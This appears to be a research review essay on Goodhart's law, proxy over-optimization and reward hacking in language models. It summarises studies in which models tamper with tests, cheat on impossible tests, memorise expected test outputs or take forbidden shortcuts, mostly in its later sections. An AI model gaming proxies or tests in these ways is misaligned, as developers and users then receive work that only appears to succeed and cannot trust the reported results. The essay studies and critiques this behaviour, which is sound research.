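*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion, because the main experiment groups questions by how much models reasoned. Comparing runs on the same question partly answers this objection. But confusion may make a model reason for longer, so even that comparison doesn't establish that long reasoning causes incoherence.

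Hägele and colleagues say they believe the objectives in their tasks weren't meaningfully misspecified, which is the study's most important limitation as evidence about proxy gaming. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, the gap between it and what the designers intended would come to dominate the error as models improve. They therefore see their results as a reason to work harder on reward hacking. The study doesn't show that capable models are too disorganized to game a proxy.

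### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

A different approach asks how well a goal predicts what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed it into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. (MacDermott had earlier worked on the utility-based repairs to Yudkowsky's bits.)

To calculate it, they take a utility function and, for each level of success an agent could have at maximizing it, construct the most random policy that achieves that level. This way, the model of the agent includes no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of competence. The measure is how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's behaviour than random choice does.

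In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and one side has cheese. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

This only partly separates goal pursuit from capability. An agent doesn't have to be optimal to count as goal-directed, but in a small simulated world, goal-directedness scores for the intended goal fell as policies became more random. They also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal area, even though the agents were still optimal, because a larger area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to.

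In principle, the measure could help with the chess program. If the program often passes up checkmate to take another piece, a utility function based on captures will predict its moves better than one based on winning. But the measure depends only on behaviour, so if the program would choose the same moves with or without search, it gets the same score either way.

It also doesn't provide a common scale, because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and the options at each one. A program that chooses among 30 moves 40 times could score up to 40 × ln 30, or about 136, while the mouse can't exceed 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues add that the result depends heavily on which variables the observer measures. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring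 a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems in their definition, argues that looking for goals inside a model has its own difficulties, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

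## Whether equal amounts of optimization produce equal gaming

The continuum claim might need only a rough unit of optimization, as long as equal amounts lead to roughly equal gaming. Best-of-n sampling is the easiest place to start, because it is simple enough to measure in several ways at once.

### Four measurements of one procedure

The table assumes that answers rarely repeat and never tie on the proxy.

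| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Expected bits on the proxy | Chance that the winner outscores a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 10.8 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 99.998% |

The KL divergences come from the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. The bits depend on the share of the reference policy's answers that score at least as well as the winner. That share varies between batches of draws, and the average number of bits is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/ln 2. A single draw averages 1.4 bits even without any selection, because a random answer beats some of the others by luck.

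Someone comparing 60,000 draws with 1,000 could fairly say that the optimization is 60, 1.7, or 1.5 times as strong, or practically the same, depending on which column they use.

Part of this disagreement is only about where the scale starts. Converted to bits, the KL divergences in the last three rows are 2.6, 8.5 and 14.4, and the expected bits are higher by 2.2 or 2.3 each time. So for this procedure, the two leading measures differ by a nearly constant amount, which counts in favour of the single-scale view.

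But the agreement depends on the model giving varied answers. Many researchers had treated the KL formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper limit. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers and the proxy prefers one of them. With 60,000 draws, the preferred answer is almost always selected, but the true KL divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 10.0.

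They also prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. For 60,000 draws, the error is below 0.1 nats if no answer has a probability above one in 100 billion. That condition is plausible for a long paragraph but not for a one-word reply.

A given KL divergence doesn't determine how far the proxy score will rise, either. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives limits on this rise that depend on how common extreme rewards are under the reference policy.

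### The same selection with different errors

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the true objective, so selecting for the proxy partly selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads outside the range where the correlation held, to outcomes that behave very differently. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, since the behavior changes sharply.

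*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the other two. In causal Goodhart, changing the proxy may not affect the true objective because the link between them isn't causal. For example, informative answers may be both longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the proxy on purpose.

Normally distributed noise that is independent of the true score gives pure regressional Goodhart. Let V be the true score, X the error and U = V + X the proxy score, with V and X averaging zero. The average true score of outputs with proxy score u is then

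E[V | U = u] = u × Cov(V, U) / Var(U)

If V and X both have a variance of 1, this is u/2, the even split between quality and luck described earlier. The best of 16 draws has an average proxy score of 2.5 and an average true score of 1.25. These averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3 for 1,000 draws and to 6.0 and 3.0 for 60,000, and the average true score never declines as draws are added.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to errors correlated with the true score. If a and b are the variances of V and X, and c is their covariance, the fraction u/2 becomes u(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Since a + c is the covariance between the true score and the proxy, the fraction is positive for any proxy that was positively correlated with the true score to begin with.

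They call this the benign Goodhart's law because the true score keeps rising even though the proxy stops being informative among the selected outputs. In the equal-variance example, the correlation between proxy and true score is 0.71 across all outputs but only about 0.2 among those with proxy scores above 6.

Errors of the same typical size can produce completely different outcomes if their distributions have different shapes. In the next table, the true score is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each of the three kinds of error is independent of the true score and has a standard deviation of about 0.087, so each proxy has a correlation of 0.96 with the true score. Selecting with b bits means keeping the top 1/2^b of outputs by proxy score. The power-law error is always at least 0.1, and its chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³.

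| Bits of selection | True score, normal error | True score, exponential error | True score, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

After 5 bits of optimization, the three proxies give similar results. After 20 bits, optimizing one proxy yields nearly the best outputs available, while optimizing another has lost almost all of its earlier gains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that exponential errors lead to a plateau like the one in the table, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. They call the law strong when further optimization does harm, as it does with power-law errors.

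The results differ because the error distribution determines how much a higher true score helps an output reach a given proxy score. To reach a proxy score of m, a good output with a true score of 1 needs an error of m − 1, while a worthless output with a true score of 0 needs an error of m. With exponential errors, the good output is about 100,000 times as likely to reach m, however high m is. With normal errors, its advantage grows as m rises. With power-law errors, its advantage shrinks, and at 20 bits of selection, where m is about 10.7, the good output is only 1.3 times as likely to reach m.

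El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting more narrowly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of outputs can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true score. With a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14%. In the table's example, the formula gives the top 30%, but selecting with the power-law proxy keeps improving the true score until about the top 7%, and selecting with the normal proxy keeps improving it however narrow the selection, so a developer can't work out where to stop from the correlation alone.

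They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to prefer what they have already seen. The proxy estimated the users' satisfaction but understated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. Picking one version out of 100,000 is only slightly more selection than best-of-60,000, which raised the true score by three standard deviations in the example with normal noise.

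### Huge proxy gains at almost no distance

With power-law errors, it took many bits of selection to lose the early gains. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can also get an enormous proxy score while hardly moving from the reference policy. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The construction goes as follows:

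1. Choose a large threshold t, and let p(t) be the reference policy's chance of producing an output whose error exceeds t.
2. Raise the total probability of those outputs to c/t, where c is a constant, and scale down everything else to compensate.
3. The average error rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the outputs now have errors larger than t.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln[1/p(t)].
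5. With a heavy tail, ln[1/p(t)] grows more slowly than t does, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases.

The table uses p(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, with a true score that always lies between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, before | Chance of exceeding it, after | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average error | Largest possible change in average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
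| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 15 | 0.0001 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.000001 |

Nearly all of the gain on the proxy is error, and a developer watching the KL divergence would think almost nothing had happened. With the exponential tail p(t) = e^(−t), which isn't heavy, the same construction gives a KL divergence close to 10 nats however large t is.

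The average number of bits on the proxy doesn't reveal the problem either. In the second row, the new outputs score about 50 bits each, but they are so rare that they add only 0.005 bits to the average. The chi-squared divergence would reflect the change, because these outputs have become 100 billion times more likely.

The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may never find one. In the second row, the reference policy would need about 10¹⁵ attempts to produce one output of the kind the new policy exploits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that the outcome depends on how training unfolds, but suggests that training will probably bring almost no true gain if a developer caps the KL divergence and the errors are heavy-tailed.

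Tests of two open reward models in 2024, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, found no clear sign of heavy tails. The larger model's scores were roughly normally distributed for text from a chatbot, but ambiguous for random strings. The tests also included a search for strings with unusually high rewards. If a policy used the best of these 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.02, a very small gain for 13 nats of optimization. However, there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the search can't rule out heavy tails.

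### Errors that depend on the true score

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of a true score with no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true score without limit. Yet the gold scores in the experiments by Gao and colleagues peaked and then fell. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the most likely explanation is that reward models' errors depend on the quality of the answer.

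One of the paper's examples has errors that average zero at every level of quality and never have heavy tails. The true score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre outputs, with true scores between −1 and 1, have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, while the proxy scores all other outputs perfectly. Outputs with a proxy score of at least 1 have an average true score of 0.74, but for outputs with a proxy score of at least 4 the average is only 0.32. Excellent outputs are rare, and mediocre ones with lucky errors crowd them out. (The paper gives the limit under extreme selection as 0. It is actually 1, because the better mediocre outputs need less luck, but either way the true score stops far short of what independent errors would allow.)

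Dependence between error and quality can do far more damage than this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, yet selection drives the average true score towards minus infinity. The errors have the thickest tails for the worst outputs, so those outputs receive nearly all of the highest proxy scores.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which the true score averages 1, worse outputs tend to have larger errors, and the errors overall follow a power law. They find that the true score falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, the opposite of what one might expect.

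But they compare the tails at equal proxy scores, and a lighter tail makes any given score rarer, so reaching it takes more selection. The difference disappears when the amount of selection is equal. Keeping the top fraction α of outputs leaves an average true score of about α whether the tail is light or heavy, so 10 bits of selection leave about 0.001 in both cases. Equal amounts of optimization therefore produce equal harm within this family of proxies, but the family is narrow because the errors all depend on the true score in the same way.

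### What the proxy omits and what the optimizer can reach

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents the model behind Neth's example of happiness and beauty. Several valued attributes compete for a limited budget, and the proxy counts only some of them. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum, because otherwise the optimizer could reduce that attribute further to raise one that the proxy counts.

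In one of their examples, a content platform values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that none of the four can go below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to 14.1 when the proxy reaches its maximum.

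Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. If pushing the world far enough in any direction is always either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility below any given level. If the first condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimized without unlimited loss.

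This supports the idea that fully optimizing an incomplete proxy is dangerous, whatever the method. But the loss depends on what the optimizer can sacrifice. If the platform's optimizer couldn't change diversity or well-being, no amount of optimization could reduce the total. It couldn't increase the total either, since the platform has already used its whole budget.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses geometry to analyze agents that make a series of decisions. How often an agent takes each action in each situation defines a point in a space with many dimensions. The points an agent can reach form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in that space, and the further the agent's point lies in that direction, the higher its score.

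Suppose the proxy and the true reward are 60° apart. As long as the agent can move freely in the proxy's direction, each unit of movement adds 0.5 to the true score, the cosine of 60°. Then the agent reaches a face and has to move along it, at 45° to the proxy's direction. If the face slopes towards the true reward, the path is 15° from the true reward, and each unit adds 0.97. If the face slopes away, the path is 105° from the true reward, and each unit subtracts 0.26. The proxy score rises equally fast in both cases.

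The paper uses this geometry to derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids a decline. In the example, a developer who knows just that the two rewards are at most 60° apart can be sure of further gains only while the path stays within 30° of the proxy's direction. A cautious developer would therefore stop at the face, even if continuing along it would have helped.

The researchers also tested how common declines are in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They increased the optimization pressure by making the agents' choices less random. The same range of pressure produced a decline in 19.3% of the experiments and no decline in the rest. The paper describes this rate as a "high probability" of a decline.

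The paper also cites a result by Joar Skalse and others that seems to rule out safe proxies. It states that for any environment and true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable. A proxy is hackable in this sense if it ranks one policy above another that is better under the true reward.

Maximizing a hackable proxy can still produce the best policy. For example, three policies might have true scores of 1, 2 and 3 and proxy scores of 1, 2 and 5, so that the proxy ranks every pair correctly. An agent that follows the third policy 45% of the time and the first policy otherwise averages 2.8 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true objective. The proxy ranks this mixture above the second policy, which is truly better, so the proxy is hackable. But an agent that maximizes the proxy always follows the third policy, which is also the best one by the true objective.

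In the setting that Marklund and colleagues study, fully maximizing the proxy really is catastrophic unless the proxy carries enough information. They assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that these rewards are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about. For the result to be safe, they prove that the proxy must satisfy

information about the true reward ≥ D/p

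Here p measures attainability. Each outcome is scored by the agent's best chance of bringing it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these scores. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the lowest true reward that counts as safe, and the other with probability slightly above the average true reward from maximizing an unrelated objective.

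With a safe level of 0.5, a level of 0.001 for the second coin and p at one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits of information. It needs so many because the agent probably can't reach any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify a very long list of them.

The assumption of independent rewards is hard to accept, since it means that learning one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. If each group contained 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome had its own one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, p would rise to about one in 1,000 and the requirement would fall to 4,000 bits. They argue that grouping wouldn't help much in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, and the higher requirement depends heavily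 on that argument.

These are bits of information about the objective, not bits of optimization. The agent optimizes as hard as possible in every case the theorem covers, and whether the outcome can be safe depends on the proxy.

### Holding the proxy and the method fixed

A defender of the single scale can reply that these comparisons are unfair because they keep changing the proxy. Nobody expects ten bits of selection on a good exam to do the same damage as ten bits on a bad one. When the proxy and the method are fixed, every measure in the best-of-n table ranks 16 draws below 1,000 and 1,000 below 60,000, and the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are smooth and predictable.

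This reply orders the amounts of optimization correctly, but the amounts of harm may not follow the same order. In the example with mediocre outputs, the true score falls as selection tightens and then recovers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar pattern in numerical calculations with log-normal errors, where the true score rose, fell and then rose above its first peak. They warn that these calculations may not be reliable.

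In the continuum claim, the proxy and the method also differ, because one system is a robot arm and the other is a superhuman AI. A single number for the amount of optimization therefore isn't enough to predict the AI's gaming from the arm's. The prediction would also require knowing how heavy the tails of the proxy's errors are, how the errors depend on the true score, and what the optimizer can sacrifice to raise the proxy.

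Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating their curves, even for one proxy and one method. They expect that the curves may break down for models powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs weren't.

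## Whether a larger model games more when training against the proxy is light

Two optimizers that use the same proxy and method can still differ in size and in how much training they have had. If a model with several hundred billion parameters and a small model each get only fifty updates against the same reward model, would the larger one game the proxy more or less?

Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often gamed the proxy more, but those networks were trained only on the proxy. A language model acquires a great deal of knowledge in pretraining, so its size could matter even before it is trained on the proxy.

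### What pretraining might contribute

A larger model has probably picked up more ways to raise a score, including ways its designers wouldn't want. If it already uses an exploit now and then, a little training may be enough to make the exploit common, so light training may be most dangerous in the largest models.

But a larger model also tends to better understand what people mean by an instruction, and it can more often do what they ask. On this reading, a lightly trained large model mostly does the intended task and games the proxy less than a smaller model does.

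A simple calculation suggests that both could be right. Suppose a model either attempts a task honestly and succeeds with probability h, or uses an exploit that always succeeds. Success scores 1 on the proxy and failure scores 0. Suppose also that training changes how often the model uses the exploit, but not how good it is at the task. For the policy that best trades off the proxy score against a KL penalty,

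odds of the exploit after training = odds before training × e^(s(1 − h))

where s is one divided by the weight of the penalty, so a higher s means more training pressure. The table uses invented values.

| Task | Model | Exploit use before training | Honest success | Pressure at which exploit use reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Large | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 69 |
| Moderate | Small | 1 in a million | 20% | 17 |
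| Hard | Large | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 7.7 |
| Hard | Small | 1 in a million | 0% | 13.8 |

On the moderate task, the small model adopts the exploit under much less pressure than the large model, even though it initially used it a thousand times less often. It has more to gain from the exploit because its honest attempts usually fail. On the hard task, neither model gets far honestly, and the large model adopts the exploit under less pressure because it used it more often at the start. The effect of size may therefore depend on how hard the task is for each model, and studies that ignore this could easily contradict one another.

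### Studies that vary the size of the model

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model, then repeated the comparison with a much larger reward model. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence and fell short of the proxy scores by almost the same amount, although the researchers had expected the bigger policy to over-optimize substantially faster. The bigger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training.

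The 6-billion-parameter policy had also moved less from its starting point after the same number of updates. If the shortfall depends on distance in the same way for both policies, the larger one would have had a slightly smaller shortfall after equal training. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra size may only have helped the policy model the human demonstrations it had learned to imitate, without adding optimization power against the reward model. They describe the comparison as a brief exploration, and two sizes that differ by a factor of five can't establish a trend.

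Newer experiments on larger models have conflicting results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three policies, two of them with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions. One language model graded their answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models stood in for the true objective. All three policies ended with similar scores from the training grader, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel, which suggests a smaller gap between proxy and true performance. Yet as training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the points that the training grader had newly awarded, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three policies.

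In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the exploit rate at the end of training was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. A separate measure of how well each model had learned what the evaluator would accept, and how to exploit it, rose with the exploit rate. But one 8-billion-parameter model scored highest on that measure among the models compared and exploited the proxy only 48% of the time, less than other models trained to follow instructions, so knowing how to exploit a proxy evidently doesn't by itself determine how often a model does it.

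*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that gaming became less common as models that answer questions about images grew to 32 billion parameters, though it never disappeared. The largest model had the lowest rate, 11.9%, when trained with the better of two reward designs. Even that model did badly with the other design, which rewarded only outcomes.

The most informative comparison is in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which used small grid games presented to the models as text. The agent sees one reward (the proxy), and the experimenters also record a hidden one (the true objective). In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a forbidden area, and the visible reward includes the penalty for crossing it only if a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but the visible reward comes from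 crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the agent can also earn it by stepping on and off a single tile.

The researchers trained four models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and also tested much stronger models without training them on the games. The table shows some of the scores, with the proxy first and the true objective second.

| Model | Training on the game | Absent Supervisor | Boat Race |
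|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | −50 / −56 | −24 / −23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 25 / 10 | 22 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | −63 / −63 | −35 / −29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reinforcement learning | 40 / 25 | 22 / 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 28 / 13 | 9 / 13 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | None | 22 / 5 | −20 / −9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | None | 26 / 12 | 24 / 48 |

(The scores after training are approximate. One of the three 7B runs on Absent Supervisor stalled, and the 14B runs stopped before they had converged.)

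In Absent Supervisor, the trained 14B model did better than the 7B model on both scores, and both had a shortfall of about 15 points. Çağatan and Zhao describe the shortfall as narrowing at 14B, but their rounded figures don't show this. Size could still affect gaming, because the shortfall consists of penalties that the agent doesn't see, and an agent that always takes the short route probably incurs about as many of these as it can. The untrained stronger models have shortfalls of 13 to 17 points, so they may be at the same limit.

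Boat Race is a better test of the two readings. The trained models earned about 22 points on the proxy by going back and forth, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by completing laps. Because the two strategies score almost the same, training harder on the proxy puts little pressure on a model to switch. The outcome depends on which strategy the model tries first. The trained models immediately found the nearby reward and never sampled a full lap.

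Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out the purpose of the game without being told, which supports the view that understanding the designers' intent reduces gaming. But that understanding didn't come from size alone, since Qwen3-235B-Instruct has the same number of parameters and did badly. Telling it to complete laps raised its true score from −9 to 22, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without that instruction.

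A model can also get a high true score through a misunderstanding. In another game, the safe behaviour was not to resist being switched off, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the tile that switched it off for an item to collect.

### Gaming less or failing less

Coding agents seem to provide strong evidence that more capable models game less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 programming tasks, from a data parser whose reference version has about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. Agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test would require both in a single query. The specification called for everything in the hidden tests, so a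 program that met it should pass both sets.

Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps.

This result is weak evidence about the effect of model size. MMLU is a rough measure of capability, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and the models also came from different developers with different training methods.

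A bigger problem is that nearly every model passed almost all of the visible tests. If every model passes 98% of them, the gap is 98 minus the hidden score, so a model that passes 70% of the hidden tests has a gap of 28 points and one that passes 40% has a gap of 58. Saying that stronger models have smaller gaps then means little more than that they pass more hidden tests, which would be true even if none of them were gaming anything.

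When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. One agent assigned to write a compiler had memorized the expected results of the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those but none of the hidden ones. Much more often, the agents had built parts that worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues' measure counts this as reward hacking, though they concede that it isn't deliberate.

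They also added tests of combined features to the visible set. If the agents had neglected combinations only because nothing rewarded them, this should have closed the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, but rose by 25 points for the compiler and barely changed for several other tasks. In those cases, the agents probably couldn't get the features to work together. The gap is a reasonable measure of shortfall, but it doesn't measure how often a model chose an exploit over an honest solution it could have produced.

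*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, the reverse of the trend in SpecBench. GPT-5, the highest-performing model, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

The two trends are compatible if the earlier calculation is roughly right. No model can succeed honestly on an impossible task, so greater skill gives a model no reason to avoid exploits and makes it better at finding them. But two newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet despite being more capable, so developers can apparently reduce cheating while capability rises.

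### The same size with different training

Training pressure is easier to study in pairs of models with the same size and pretrained starting point. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as processing data and searching logs. Each job offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or copying an answer from a file that the model wasn't meant to use. Automated rules flagged exploits in the run logs. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

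The key comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited 13.9% of the time (10.0% to 18.5%). The difference was similar in all four task families.

Capacity can't explain this difference, but it isn't clear what does. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly by imitating example answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' entire post-training differs. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit, or V3's examples may have suppressed exploits that the pretrained model would have used. Testing the pretrained model would help decide between these explanations.

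The models' capability only weakly predicted how much they gamed. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with no detected exploits, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% with an exploit rate of 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate in Thaman's published figures is only about 0.26.

Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the available exploits unchanged. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. For any one model with a rate near zero, the increase could be chance, but an increase in all 13 is unlikely to be. The calculation would also predict an increase, since a lower chance of honest success makes the exploit more attractive.

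*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. Three of the eight settings were coding tasks. In one of these, a model could invent a summary of a missing article, and in one of the non-coding settings, it could record an invalid sale to meet a quota.

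| Before reasoning training | After reasoning training |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT | OLMo-3-32B-Think |

The exploit rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier value. The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, perhaps because the earlier OLMo model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning. On average, exploit rates rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. The training included a lot of mathematics and coding, so the models may have carried over habits from tasks like those in the coding settings.

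Some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings. A model that can't get far enough to use an exploit will have a low exploit rate even if it would use one it reached.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. For DeepSeek, the increase from V3 to R1 was 56%, whereas Thaman's figures for V3 and R1-Zero differ by a factor of 23. The two comparisons used different reasoning models and different tasks, and ratios are unstable when the starting rate is close to zero.

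Both studies tested models on tasks that, as far as anyone knows, the models had not been trained on, so none had been optimized against the particular proxy. The models differed in how much reinforcement learning they had undergone on other proxies. Such evidence shows that heavy training on other proxies can leave a model ready to exploit a new one, but it doesn't show how much training that takes.

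### How little training it can take

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the dose more directly. Its models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and submit the answer as a small program. The proxy was whether the program passed its test, and the true objective was whether the arithmetic was correct. A model could also pass by tampering with the test or the problem.

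When the researchers trained eight models on the proxy with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to tamper. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though nothing in the reward discouraged cheating.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that passed by cheating. The models hardly ever tampered at the start of reinforcement learning, but several began tampering within 100 updates. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reached tampering rates of 80–90% during training.

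When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions and repeated the process with the 7-billion-parameter model, tampering stayed near zero. So a few bad examples were enough to make an exploit available, and ordinary training on the proxy then led the model to use it. This is good evidence that a small amount of training can bring out severe gaming.

The study is weaker evidence about size. The smaller fine-tuned models tampered less, at rates below 20%. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly tampered, while one of the two models that tampered without needing bad examples had only 3 billion parameters. When the researchers raised the share of cheating solutions to between 5% and 20% in a smaller dataset, three 3-billion-parameter models tampered at rates of roughly 19% to 80%. Small models may therefore just need a larger share of cheating examples. The models also covered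 a narrow range of sizes and came from different families.

The bad examples may also have taught the models something new rather than brought out what they had learned in pretraining. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always tampered with the test, while the 3-billion-parameter model that discovered cheating during reinforcement learning changed the problem. If the examples had only triggered an exploit learned in pretraining, there would be less reason to expect such different methods.

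*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and others, used much more concentrated training data, mostly deliberate exploits of harmless tasks. According to Thaman, the fine-tuned models then exploited new kinds of task and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated situations. Khalifa and colleagues also found some transfer. In their 7-billion-parameter model, the share of apparently successful solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38% on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems that the model had never trained on.

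Some models game a proxy without any training on the task. GPT-5-mini did so in the grid games, and every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested did so in most of their settings. These exploits may come from post-training rather than pretraining, because developers had already put the models through a great deal of post-training, usually including reinforcement learning on other tasks. The smaller Qwen2.5 models that Çağatan and Zhao tested before training played too badly to show much about whether they would game the reward. A clean test would need a large, competent model with almost no training beyond pretraining, and this evidence doesn't include one.

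### When gaming inflates the measure of capability

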